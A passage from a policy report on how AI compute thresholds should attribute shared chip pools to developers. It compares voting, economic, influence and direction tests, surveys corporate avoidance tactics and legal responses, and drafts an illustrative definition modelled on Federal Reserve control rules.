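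Amazon and Google also rent chips to Anthropic while building competing models, so Colossus 1 is unusual mainly because SpaceX has no reported stake in Anthropic. A rule that attributed rented chips to their owner would count compute used by Anthropic as a rival's in all three cases.

### The cases compared

Eight arrangements are too few to estimate how often the tests disagree, and they are not a random sample. They attract attention because the sums are very large or the ownership is unusual, and Anthropic calls its own governance structure "novel". Three of the eight involve Anthropic, so they are not independent. The sample also leaves out Chinese developers, smaller laboratories and companies that own the chips they use. A better estimate would start from a complete list, such as every developer that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, and cover each one's ownership and capacity contracts.

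Public documents would not be enough for that exercise. capefearadvisors found that a deal between Anthropic and the cloud company CoreWeave, reported at $6.8 billion, appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of its SEC filings. Knowing the foundation's current percentage stake in OpenAI, the voting terms of Hyperion and the full Colossus 1 contract would also change entries in the table below or make them more certain.

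The table uses a 50% threshold for votes or directors and a 25% threshold for economic interest. The influence column lists the parties with the strongest case for having influence, because regulators have not decided most of these questions.

| Case | Votes or directors | Economic interest | Influence in fact | Direction of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Probably nobody, unless the foundation's share rights count | The foundation, possibly Microsoft | OpenAI |
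| Anthropic | The trust by directors, Founder LLC by general votes | Nobody | The trust and the founders, possibly Amazon and Google | Anthropic |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Probably nobody | Zuckerberg | Meta |
| Hyperion | Blue Owl's funds, if votes follow ownership | Blue Owl's funds | Meta | Meta |
| Google chips leased to Anthropic | Unconfirmed | Broadcom, if guarantees count | Unconfirmed | Anthropic |
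| xAI's leased chips | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | xAI, if it chooses the runs |
| Stargate | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Probably OpenAI |
| Colossus 1 | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX | Anthropic, if it trains there |

The disagreements in the first three rows matter less than they appear to, because a controller such as the foundation or the trust has no known compute of its own, and adding it to the developer's group doesn't change any total. The totals would change if a broad influence test brought Microsoft, Amazon or Google into the group. In the data centre rows, the choice of test can assign an entire pool to a financier or a competitor instead of the developer that uses it.

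## How developers could avoid a definition and how rules respond

Investment funds own most of Meta's Hyperion campus, apparently because Meta wanted outside money to build it. A developer could copy this structure to escape a compute rule. Once a legislature publishes a threshold, lawyers can plan around it, and critics of bright-line tests doubt that any published threshold can stay effective for long.

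Avoidance means changing the legal arrangements around the chips while the same people continue the same computing. Training a smaller model to stay under 10^26 FLOP is not objectionable avoidance, because the legislature chose not to cover such models and the developer gives up some capability to qualify. The table below pairs the main avoidance methods with responses from existing law.

| Method | Example | Main responses |
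|---|---|---|
| Splitting spending or compute | Three sister companies spend $400 million each | Adding up companies under common control, the integrated enterprise test, veil piercing |
| Staying just below a line | A 24.9% stake under a 25% test | Adding up holders who act together, graduated presumptions |
| Using a nominee | A friendly investor holds shares and votes as instructed | Looking through to the real owner |
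| Replacing shares with options or contracts | A non-voting share plus an option to buy votes later | Counting options as exercised, a purpose-based clause |
| Reorganising before the measurement date | A stake sold in December and bought back in January | Look-back periods |
| Passing a model on in stages | One company trains a model and a sister company improves it | Counting upstream compute |

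### Splitting the work among sister companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger covers an entity that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. A parent company could avoid it by setting up three subsidiaries that spend $400 million each. The group would spend $1.2 billion, but no single company would exceed the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan foresaw this and named four bodies of law that deal with similar avoidance: common control tests in banking, the integrated enterprise test in labour law, veil piercing, and substantive consolidation in bankruptcy. They mention each only briefly, and some would help much more than others.

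The most useful rule adds up the compute of every company under common control. It applies automatically, and a developer can calculate the total before it starts training. The rule needs a definition of control, and it can fail when there is no parent company, for example if the same three founders own each company directly. The common-owner rules in tax law would cover that case.

American labour agencies and courts use the integrated enterprise test to decide whether nominally separate companies are one employer. They consider whether the companies have interrelated operations, share managers, control labour relations from one office, and have common ownership or financial control. In *Radio Union v. Broadcast Service of Mobile* (1965), the Supreme Court applied this approach to a small radio station in Alabama. The station's own receipts were below the National Labor Relations Board's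 threshold of $100,000 a year for taking cases, but the Court also counted its sister stations' receipts, and the total met the threshold.

A compute rule faces almost the same problem, and would mainly need to replace control of labour relations with control of research. A regulator would check whether one team sets the training plans for all the subsidiaries and whether they share code, staff and chips. The test's factors have no fixed weights, so borderline companies would find it hard to predict the result. It would therefore work better as a second step, for companies that the common control test misses.

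Veil piercing, in which a court ignores a company's separate legal existence and holds its owner responsible, is a limited remedy. American courts generally allow it only if the owner treated the company as an extension of itself and respecting the separation would lead to fraud or injustice. A developer that gives each subsidiary enough money, its own accounts and a board that keeps proper minutes may leave a court no grounds to pierce the veil. Courts also use the doctrine mostly after something has gone wrong, when a creditor can't collect. Substantive consolidation, in which a bankruptcy court pools the assets and debts of related companies, comes even later.

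*United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a Supreme Court case about pollution, suggests a better approach. The Court held that a parent company was not liable for a subsidiary's chemical plant merely because it controlled the subsidiary, but would be liable for its own conduct if it had managed the plant's polluting operations itself. By the same reasoning, a parent that chooses its subsidiaries' training runs is responsible for its own decisions, so a regulator using a direction test would not need to pierce the corporate veil.

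### Stakes just below a line and nominees

A developer gives up almost nothing by holding 24.9% of a pool company instead of 25%. Three developers could each hold 24.9%, or 74.7% together, and none would be a controller under a 25% test. Adding their stakes together solves this only if they act in concert, which is hard to prove when they have written nothing down. Graduated presumptions, like those the Federal Reserve uses for bank shareholdings, increase the consequences in steps as a stake rises, so a developer gains less by stopping just short of any one threshold.

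A nominee holds shares in its own name for someone else, who decides how to vote them and receives the profits. Suppose Developer A moved 25 of its 45 percentage points in the example pool to a company owned by one of its retired directors. The register would show A at 20%, below the 25% line. Banking and merger law both attribute the shares to whoever really holds the rights, so they would still count as A's if the arrangement could be proved. That may be difficult, because the side agreement may be unwritten or kept abroad. A regulator would have to find out who paid for the shares, who would lose money if their value fell, and whether the supposed owner had ever voted against A's wishes.

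A holding company placed between A and the pool is easier to deal with, because the rules for chains of ownership already look through such intermediaries and A's stake in the holding company appears in A's own records.

### Options in place of votes

In 2016 Toshiba sold its medical equipment business to Canon. Toshiba wanted to record the proceeds before its financial year ended on 31 March. The Justice Department later alleged in a complaint that this deadline left too little time to notify the merger authorities in several countries and wait for clearance, and that the two companies therefore devised a scheme.

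Canon and Toshiba had a special-purpose company called MS Holding set up. Toshiba then divided the rights in the business into 20 voting shares, a single non-voting share, and 100 options to acquire ordinary voting shares. MS Holding bought the voting shares for $900. Canon paid $6.1 billion for the non-voting share and the options, which covered about 135 million ordinary shares, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2019). Canon exercised the options only after it had filed its notification and waited.

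The trade publication DOTmed reports that MS Holding had $300 in capital and three equal shareholders: a former head of the trading house Sumitomo Corporation, a lawyer and an accountant. A test that counted votes would have treated MS Holding as the controller and found that Canon had no control, although Canon had paid almost seven million times as much as MS Holding. An economic test would have immediately identified Canon as a controller.

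According to an analysis on Mondaq, the sale to MS Holding did not by itself require notification unless the arrangement was a device for avoidance. Under premerger rule 16 CFR 801.90, as given in LegalFix's *Transactions or devices for avoidance*, regulators disregard any transaction or device that companies use to avoid their duties under the Act, and apply the law to the "substance of the transaction". The government contended that, in substance, Canon had bought the business in March. The FTC (2019) announced that Canon and Toshiba had settled in 2019 for $2.5 million each and agreed to set up compliance programmes.

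The rule gives an example in which companies A and B want to form a joint venture large enough to require notification. Instead of forming it directly, A creates an almost worthless subsidiary and sells half of it to B for a trivial price, and then both companies contribute the intended funding. Each step on its own is exempt, partly because A and B already control the subsidiary when they fund it. The rule treats the steps together as the joint venture that A and B planned from the start.

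A purpose-based clause is attractive because its drafters don't have to foresee each method of avoidance, but a regulator must prove why companies acted as they did. The complaint in the Canon case alleged both a business aim, recording the proceeds on time, and the aim of avoiding the waiting period. The government sued despite the business aim, but the case settled, so no court decided how strong the wish to avoid the law has to be.

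Companies may also decide to pay a fine if a delay is worth more to them. Ballard Spahr gives the maximum penalty in the Canon case as $42,530 a day. Over a full year, that is about $15.5 million, or a quarter of one percent of the price Canon paid. California's SB 53 has a similar weakness because its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

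A legislature can also treat options as already exercised. Under SEC rules on disclosing large shareholdings, anyone who has the right to acquire voting shares within 60 days counts as already owning them. If the holder acquired the right in order to change or influence control of the company, it counts immediately, even if it can't be exercised within 60 days. But 60 days is too short for a 90-day training run, because an option that Developer B could first exercise on day 91 would not count until day 31. A compute rule should use a period at least as long as the longest expected training run, or set no time limit.

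Counting options doesn't catch a contract that gives a developer the same power without any shares. If A gave up all its votes in return for a contractual veto over allocation, no percentage test would detect the veto. This is the best argument for keeping an influence or direction test as a backstop to the numeric tests.

### Changing the facts before the measurement date

If a rule measures control on one day of the year, developers can avoid it by reorganising the day before. SB 53 has a less obvious gap: it adds affiliates' revenue for the preceding calendar year to the developer's own, but doesn't give a date on which a company must be an affiliate. Suppose an investor with $2 billion in revenue controls a developer with $50 million, and sells its controlling stake on 30 December. If the investor must still be an affiliate in January, only the developer's $50 million counts. If it is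 enough to have been an affiliate during the year being measured, the total is $2.05 billion.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger handles timing better because it uses both last year's spending and this year's plans. A developer that cuts its spending in January is still covered because of last year's total, and a newcomer can be covered as soon as it adopts a large enough budget.

A developer can still avoid a threshold based on calendar-year spending by spreading its spending across two years. If it spends $1.8 billion evenly from July to the following June, it spends $900 million in each calendar year and stays below the threshold. A rule covering any consecutive 12 months would count all $1.8 billion. It would require monthly accounts, which a developer of that size surely keeps.

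For ownership, the Federal Reserve's 2020 control rule has a two-year look-back. A company that controlled a bank during the past two years, and still holds 15% or more of any class of its voting shares, is generally presumed to still control it. In the example pool, a similar rule would stop A from escaping a 25% test by selling down from 45% to 20% the week before a training run. It would also cover A if it had sold in good faith and lost all its influence, so A needs a way to rebut the presumption.

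### Training a model in stages

Companies can also divide the training itself. Suppose companies X, Y and Z have the same parent. X trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and gives the weights to Y. Y adds 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning and passes the model to Z, which spends another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on fine-tuning. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which is above the threshold in SB 53. Whether SB 53 covers the model depends on two definitions in its text, which Counsel Stack reproduces.

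The first is the definition of a frontier model. The count includes the original training run and any later modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On a narrow reading, "the developer" is the one company whose status is in question. Z would count its own fine-tuning and X's original run, because the definition doesn't specify who must have carried out the original run. Z would not count Y's reinforcement learning, so the total would be 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and Z's model would not be a frontier model. The Legislature mentioned affiliates in the revenue test but not here, and courts often treat such a difference as deliberate.

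On a broad reading, the definition counts all the compute the model "was trained using", regardless of who supplied it. The sentence about modifications begins with "shall include", so its list is not exhaustive. All three stages would count, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The broad reading seems better for this definition, since under the narrow one, whether the same weights were a frontier model would depend on how many companies had handled them.

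The second definition is a bigger obstacle. A frontier developer must have trained or started training a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" more than the threshold amount of compute. X used 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and Y and Z used 1.5 × 10^25 each. On this wording, none of the three companies is a frontier developer, even if the finished model is a frontier model. Their parent's revenue doesn't change this, because the revenue test applies only to a company that is already a frontier developer. A group with $10 billion in revenue could therefore train a frontier model without having any of the duties.

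A regulator could try to apply the law to the parent instead. If the parent planned all three stages and told its subsidiaries to carry them out, it arguably initiated the training and used all of the compute through them. A court might accept this if documents showed that the parent made the technical decisions, but would be less likely to if each subsidiary had its own research staff and real freedom to decline. So SB 53 probably covers a staged run that one company directs openly, but that depends on a broad reading of "used".

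Without the condition about the person's own compute, a small company that downloaded a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model and spent a few thousand dollars adjusting it could become a frontier developer. An amendment would therefore have to count the compute of affiliates but not that of unaffiliated developers. Adding the words "together with its affiliates", which SB 53 already uses for revenue, to the definition of a frontier developer would do this. New York's law may need less change, since its definition of a person includes a group acting in concert.

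### Counting upstream compute

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, try to prevent staged training by letting several legal entities in formal partnership count as a single developer. They explain that this would stop companies from splitting a project by publishing a partly trained model for a partner to finish, as long as the companies had a contract to do so. The contract condition suits independent partners better than sister companies such as X, Y and Z, which may have no contract with each other because their parent can tell them what to do. The definition would therefore also need to mention common control.

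Casper and colleagues' general principle is to count everything a developer spends on a project, including what it buys from others, but to exempt openly available resources that it gets for free. The exemption is practical because nobody may know how much compute went into an old open model, and anyone else can use that model too. But a developer could publish its own half-finished model and then download it for free, so that the compute already used to train it would be exempt. They suggest closing this loophole with a look-back period of, for example, six months before development begins. A developer could still wait seven months, but starting from a model that old would be a real disadvantage because new models appear so often.

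Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, is a less visible way to keep compute out of the count. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. Casper and colleagues point out that this figure left out the cost of R1, the teacher that had improved V3's abilities. Under their principles, the teacher's compute counts. Suppose a sister company trained a teacher with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer then trained its own model with 3 × 10^25. Neither run alone passes 10^26 FLOP, but together they used 1.2 × 10^26.

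Casper and colleagues would also count discarded experiments that were part of the project. The European Commission's guidelines exclude these, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has recommended excluding discarded branches of development. Casper and colleagues warn that such exclusions let developers reclassify useful work. They acknowledge that their approach also has an unclear boundary, because a laboratory's basic research may contribute to several later models without clearly belonging to any of them.

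Two of their other proposals would make avoidance harder. Separate thresholds for cost and compute would catch a developer that replaced machine-generated training data with human-written data, since that lowers its compute but raises its costs. Developers would also have to file itemised reports that justify each exemption and estimate. A developer that excluded a sister company's work would have to record the exclusion in its report, and a regulator could check it against the pool operator's logs.

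### Whether evasion would be obvious

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that evasion would be a serious problem. They estimate that five to ten American firms operate at the frontier, and argue that with so few, a bad-faith attempt to escape would be particularly obvious. The argument is convincing when applied to the developers themselves, because a laboratory with well-known models and thousands of employees would struggle to pass itself off as four unrelated small companies.

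It is less convincing for the companies around them, such as pool companies, lenders and nominees, which are far more numerous and mostly unknown to the public. One example is Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore. American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it helped Chinese companies get access to restricted Nvidia chips. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that they had disclosed no charges by mid-November 2026. Megaspeed says it obeys the law. Malaysia's prime minister has said there is no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware left Malaysia, though officials there were still investigating, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The suspicions concern export controls, not a training threshold, but a regulator enforcing a threshold would have the same difficulty finding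 out who controls the chips.

Megaspeed began in 2015 under another name, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Its ownership changed twice in 2023, and Swiftdata, then a new company, has been its sole shareholder since November of that year. The same man is the only director of both companies. The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* reports that an interior design firm had worked at Swiftdata's registered address for more than four years. The designer said he had never heard of either company. Megaspeed's assets grew from about $33 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024, and its liabilities grew even faster.

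The share register therefore shows that Swiftdata holds 100% of the shares, but almost nothing about where the money came from. Some of it may have come from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Corporate records show that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged equipment and other assets in June 2024 to Apex, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns (The Straits Times, *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, 2026). Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell, alleged that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars to Megaspeed through Apex. That claim remains unproven. The Financial Times separately reported that Alibaba was one of Megaspeed's major customers.

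If Alibaba did finance the chips, neither a voting test nor a share ownership test would connect it to them, because a lender with security over equipment owns no shares. BIS's Affiliates Rule would also fail to connect them, even if it were in force. An influence test might succeed, since Alibaba could have been both lender and customer. A direction test would need records of who ran which jobs, and those have not been published. Contracts may therefore have served in place of share ownership here, though nobody has shown that anyone designed them for that purpose.

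The history supports half of Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument. A little-known company buying billions of dollars' worth of chips did attract attention, and investigators opened a case within about a year of its change of ownership. But proving who controls a company is much harder than noticing that something looks odd. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed and Apex to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, about two years later, which is enough time for eight 90-day training runs. Trade diplomacy may explain part of the delay, because the department had added no companies since October 2025, according to bdnews24's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips.

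One response is to make the companies prove who owns them. The Affiliates Rule includes a duty to resolve doubts about the size of a listed owner's stake, which Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) identifies as Red Flag 29. But that duty would not arise if the exporter knew of no listed owner, as might happen with an owner like Swiftdata. A compute rule should go further and require a pool company to identify the people who ultimately own and finance it before it sells a very large allocation. A legislature can't easily compel a shell company abroad to answer, but it can forbid the developers and chip suppliers within its reach from dealing with a pool that won't. Nvidia's decision in June 2025 to stop selling to Megaspeed suggests that suppliers have the means to act.

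### What firms do at published thresholds

Economists can look for avoidance without knowing firms' motives. If firms ignore a threshold, the number of firms or deals should change smoothly across it. A cluster just below the threshold, known as bunching, suggests that some firms adjusted to stay under it.

American merger notifications show this pattern. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023) found about 40% more deals than expected just below the values at which companies must notify the authorities. Those deals tended to have contract terms that left more room to negotiate a lower official value, which suggests that some buyers changed the stated price more than the deal itself.

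Antitrust authorities can still challenge a merger that nobody had to report, but they seem to do so rarely. Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) found that after Congress raised the main notification threshold to $50 million, investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors became much more common among those deals. Deals that still required notification showed no similar change. A compute rule that relied on inspectors to find unreported developers might have the same problem.

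France applies many of its labour rules to firms with 50 or more employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found that firms bunched just below 50 employees in data from 1995 to 2007, and estimated that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. Askenazy and colleagues (2022) later compared firms' own declarations with payroll records and concluded that some of the firms had under-reported their staff, so part of the bunching did not reflect their real size.

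None of these thresholds concerns ownership or computing, so the 40% figure is weak evidence of how many developers would avoid a compute rule. Bunching would also be hard to detect among so few developers. If ten developers train large models and three report 9 × 10^25 FLOP, that could easily be chance. The regulator would have to examine the three cases individually, which is feasible with so few.

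The French discrepancy between declarations and payrolls is the more useful warning, because compute totals also start as a company's own estimate. With the European Commission's 30% margin for error, a model that took 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could be reported as 9.8 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. The guidelines require the developer's best judgement, so deliberately choosing a low figure would breach them, but the regulator would have to show that the developer knew the figure was too low. The first evidence to request would be the pool operator's record of chip-hours.

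## Combining the tests in one workable definition

Under a numeric threshold, a developer knows its status before training starts but can easily plan around the test. An open standard is harder to avoid, but the developer may wait more than a year to learn its status. Drafters of a combined definition have to decide how much certainty to give up for coverage. American banking law has involved this tradeoff since 1970, and its most detailed treatment is in the Federal Reserve's 2020 control rule.

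### The Federal Reserve's tiers

Congress added an open standard, "controlling influence", to the banking statute in 1970 because companies could structure investments to stay below the statute's numeric tests for votes and directors. The statute is unclear about investors with between 5% and 25% of the votes, so the Federal Reserve Board looked at all the facts of each relationship. The Board read the standard broadly, and a federal court agreed that the "mere potential for manipulation of a bank" was enough to meet it.

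Investors found the results hard to predict. Manatt's *Passive-Aggressive* quotes Randal Quarles, then the Board's vice chair for supervision, who called the process "Delphic and hermetic" and said it had mostly developed without public comment. The Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020) turned most of this practice into published presumptions. Most of these presumptions combine a share of the votes with some other tie to the company, and for some ties, a weaker one can be enough when the investor has more votes. In the table, each column adds to the one on its left.

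| Tie to the company | With 5% of the votes | With 10% | With 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | A quarter of the board, or enough directors to make or block major decisions | More than a quarter of a committee that can bind the company, or a contested bid for a quarter of the board | The chair of the board |
| Senior managers | The chief executive, or any two | | Any one |
| Business, as a share of the company's annual revenue or expenses | 10% | 5%, or any business not on market terms | 2% |
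| Contracts | Any right to restrict major decisions significantly | | |

Suppose a company has $200 million in revenue and $200 million in expenses. An investor with 5% of the votes can do just under $20 million of business with the company before the Board presumes that the investor controls it. With 15% of the votes, the limit is $4 million.

The Board presumes that some investors control a company even if they have no votes in it. It does so if the investor holds one-third of the company's total equity (which includes non-voting shares), has a contract to manage the company, or includes the company in its own accounts under American accounting rules.

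The Board's proposed business test also counted business that made up a large part of the investor's own revenue or expenses. The Board dropped this provision because it agreed with commenters that such business gives the investor a reason to influence the company but not the means. The same objection applies to economic tests that rely on motive alone. The Board kept its equity presumption partly because it believed that large shareholders can have influence even without votes, since managers listen to a shareholder whose departure could alarm other investors.

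### How an investor rebuts a presumption

The Board first sends the investor a preliminary finding of control and the facts behind it. The investor has 30 days, or longer if the Board agrees, to offer a plan for ending the control, apply for permission to keep it, or contest the finding. To contest it, the investor submits written evidence, which may include copies of its agreements with the company. The investor might show that another large shareholder can block the decisions it wants. The Board must hold a hearing or similar proceeding if the investor asks for one and important facts are in dispute, but an investor that doesn't reply loses its right to a hearing. The Board then issues a final order.

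The Board also presumes that an investor has no control if it holds less than 10% of every class of votes and has none of the ties that create a presumption of control. The Board can still find control on unusual facts, but it generally doesn't expect to do so when no presumption of control applies.

Formal proceedings are rare, according to the law firm Goodwin (2020). Investors often treat the presumptions as bright lines, arrange their deals to stay outside them, and consult the Board's staff. A drafter should therefore set each presumption at a level that would be acceptable even if nobody rebutted it.

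### What has changed since 2020

The Federal Reserve postponed the rule's start date from 1 April 2020, but the rule seems to have changed little since. CustomsMobile's June 2026 copy of the section on who controls securities cites only the 2020 rule as its source.

The more useful development concerns a separate rule, Regulation O, which restricts bank loans to insiders, such as directors and major shareholders, and to companies connected with them. Regulation O has its own presumption of control, which the 2020 rule did not change. Because large asset managers hold shares in many companies through passive funds, the presumption can treat those companies as connected with an insider on the basis of these shareholdings alone. In August 2026 the Board proposed exempting such companies if the fund group meets certain conditions (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026), and it has extended the comment period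 to 4 November (Federal Reserve, 2026). A compute rule that relies on shareholdings would need a similar exemption from the start.

Regulation O also shows that fixed numbers can go decades without revision. Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Board Proposes Comprehensive Reforms To Rules On Lending To Insiders* (2026) notes that its dollar thresholds have not changed since 1994, and some not since 1979. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* says that agencies can update regulations more easily than legislatures can amend statutes, and that many regimes use both. A compute law could put the voting threshold in the statute and let a regulator adjust the percentages for money and capacity.

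### The banking rule applied to the example pool

If the pool company were a bank, Developer A and Fund D would control it because each has more than 25% of the votes. The Board would presume that Developer B controls it too, because B has half of the equity. B also has 15% of the votes and, if every customer pays the same price, provides 10% of the revenue, five times the minimum for that voting tier.

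Developer C would fall outside all the tiers. It provides 60% of the pool company's revenue, but business ties count only when the holder has at least 5% of the votes, and C has none. A contractual veto over the pool company's other customers wouldn't count either, for the same reason. The Board designed the rule this way because ordinary loan and supply contracts often restrict what a company can do, and it did not want to treat every lender as a controller. But a compute pool's largest customer may have more say over the chips than any shareholder, so a compute rule needs a presumption of control based on capacity that applies even to developers with no votes.

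### An illustrative definition

The definition below is this report's illustration, and no legislature or regulator has proposed it. It would apply to any shared pool that can perform 10^26 FLOP in a year, which takes about 8,000 chips like those in the example. A "controller" would have to register the pool and make sure the regulator gets records of its owners, customers and chip-hours. The duties to test a model and manage its risks would stay with the developer that directed the training run.

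1. A party is a controller if it has 25% or more of any class of votes in the company that owns the chips, can name half or more of its directors, or has a legal right to block the allocation of capacity. The party cannot rebut this. The same tests for votes and directors decide which companies are affiliates, and affiliates count as one party.
2. The regulator presumes that a party is a controller if it has one-third or more of the company's economic interest. A loan counts only if its return rises with the company's profits.
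3. The regulator also presumes that a party is a controller if it has reserved half or more of the capacity for at least 90 days, including renewals.
4. The regulator may find from the facts that any other party is a controller. The finding applies only to training runs that start afterwards.
5. If a pool has several controllers, each must register it, but one complete filing satisfies the duty for all of them. Each developer's training compute is the total of the runs it directs, and a run that several developers choose together counts in full for each.
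6. An investor is exempt if it trains no models, cannot direct or block the allocation of capacity by itself, and does not hold its stake on a developer's behalf. It must confirm this every year.
7. Selling chip time does not make a supplier responsible for its customers' runs, even if it can cut off a customer that fails to pay or breaks the law. A customer that buys less than half of the capacity on terms open to others does not become a controller through its purchases.
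8. Any party may ask for a ruling before a run starts. If the regulator does not answer within 30 days, the party may rely on the interpretation in its application until it does. A ruling protects only a party that disclosed all the important facts.

The 25% threshold is low for a test that nobody can rebut, but a party wrongly counted as a controller only has to help register a pool. The one-third threshold comes from the Federal Reserve. The 50% threshold for capacity is a guess at the point where a customer becomes hard to replace. A statute would also need anti-avoidance clauses, including one that treats options as already exercised. The Federal Reserve's version counts the largest number of shares that an option could produce.

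The exemption for passive investors depends on what they can do, so it does not require a promise about how they will behave. Before 2020, the Federal Reserve asked minority investors for standard written commitments to stay passive. It no longer does so in ordinary cases, though it still takes commitments from mutual fund groups and employee share plans.

### The example pool under the illustrative definition

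The next table assumes that shareholders allocate capacity by simple majority and that C reserved its whole 60% in advance.

| Party | Main fact | Controller? | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 45% of votes | Yes | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| Developer B | 50% of economic interest | Yes, unless it rebuts the presumption | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| Developer C | 60% of capacity | Yes, unless it rebuts the presumption | 1.87 × 10^26 |
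| Fund D | 40% of votes, but passive | No | 0 |

A has some reason to complain, because B and D can outvote it and it cannot block anything alone. B is in much the same position but, unlike A, gets a chance to rebut. It could show that it names no director, has no priority in the queue for chips, and pays the same price as other customers. Banking law is unfair in the same way, because an investor with 25% of the votes controls a bank even if someone else owns the other 75%.

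C should be able to rebut the presumption of control if its contract lets it leave on 30 days' notice and gives it no say over other customers. But if the pool company needs C's consent to sign another large customer, C has a right to block allocation and is a controller regardless of the presumption.

Several choices in the definition or the facts would change these results.

| Change | Effect |
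|---|---|
| The voting threshold is 50% | A is no longer a controller |
| The economic threshold is "more than half" | B is no longer a controller |
| C reserves 40% and buys the rest at short notice | The regulator no longer presumes that C is a controller |
| Allocation needs 75% of the votes | D can block, so it loses its exemption and becomes a controller |
| Every controller counts the whole pool's compute | A and B rise to 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, above the threshold |

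Only the last change affects which developers exceed 10^26 FLOP. The others change who has to register the pool. This suggests an answer to the dispute about certainty, which is that a legislature can accept presumptions and judgement about who controls a pool as long as the heavier duties depend on who directed a run, which developers usually know. If the whole pool's compute counted towards each controller, A would need to know whether it was a controller before it could tell whether its own run was covered.

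The definition also gives a sensible result for Colossus 1, the data centre that SpaceX rents to Anthropic. SpaceX would be a controller as the owner. If Anthropic has reserved the site for at least 90 days, the regulator would presume that it is a controller too. Any training Anthropic directs there would count as Anthropic's alone.

### Costs

The Federal Reserve Board expected its rule to have no major effect on the banking industry and no significant economic effect on small organisations, a group that included 2,976 small bank holding companies. It thought the rule would make deals easier to structure, and the rule created no regular reporting duties. This estimate is encouraging but hard to apply to AI developers, because the Board was comparing the rule with its own earlier practice, which had been stricter in some respects and harder to predict. Most developers have never had to register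 a compute pool, so nearly all of the work would be new. The total work might still be modest, because few developers train frontier models.

#### Confidential contracts

To rebut a presumption, B or C would have to give the regulator its contracts. A capacity contract shows how many chips a developer will have and when, so a rival who saw it could estimate the size and date of the developer's next model. Joint registration adds to this risk because competitors help prepare the same filing. Each party should be able to send its contracts directly to the regulator, and the shared filing should list only the controllers' names. Some developers will probably accept the presumption and register just to keep their contracts out of a dispute.

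The regulator should also publish its rulings in enough detail for other developers to use. This conflicts with confidentiality, as the heavily redacted British decision on Microsoft and OpenAI showed, but the regulator could publish its reasoning and replace exact figures with ranges.

#### Smaller partners

Many commenters told the Federal Reserve that low thresholds would discourage banks from investing in young technology companies. The arithmetic partly supports them, since a bank with 5% of the votes in a start-up with revenue and expenses of $5 million each reaches the limit with $500,000 of business. An analysis on JD Supra made a similar point, that the rule could make it harder for a bank to both invest in a start-up and lend to it. One commenter wanted limits of 50%, 33% and 25% of revenue or expenses in place of 10%, 5% and 2%. The Board kept its numbers, and it refused a grace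 period for start-ups because exceptions would complicate the rule. The comments were predictions, largely from people with an interest in looser rules, so they are weak evidence of how much investment the rule prevented.

The minimum pool size would exempt most small ventures. A university that rents 2% of a large pool would also have nothing to file. The definition is harder on a small developer that has a large share of a big pool and might have no lawyers of its own. In that case, the pool company should do most of the record-keeping.

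Small partners can also cross a threshold without doing anything. Suppose a developer has 30% of the economic interest and the pool company buys back another shareholder's 15%. The developer now has 30/85, or about 35%, and the regulator would presume it is a controller. The Federal Reserve avoids this by requiring an investor to recalculate its equity only when it acquires more, and a compute rule could do the same.

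Existing contracts are another problem. Cleary Gottlieb's *Federal Reserve’s Final Rule on Control* (2020) describes banks deciding how to handle existing investments and deals about to close. The Board gave no general exemption for older investments but said it did not expect to reopen arrangements it had already reviewed. A compute regulator would have no earlier reviews to rely on, and some capacity contracts run for ten years, so it would need to allow a transition period of perhaps a year.

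#### Shared safety research

Developers might want to set aside part of a pool for testing each other's models. Suppose B and C reserve 10,000 of the example pool's chips for this and agree that each can veto how the other uses them. Read literally, the definition would make both of them controllers because each could block the allocation of some capacity. Neither could rebut this, so lawyers might well advise against the project.

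An exception for vetoes over safety testing would help, but it needs limits, because 10,000 chips at 40% utilisation can perform about 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, enough to train a frontier model. The exception should cover only tests that leave the models' weights unchanged, and the developers should keep records of each job. Nobody appears to have measured how much rules on joint control discourage safety research.

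#### Ownership and usage data

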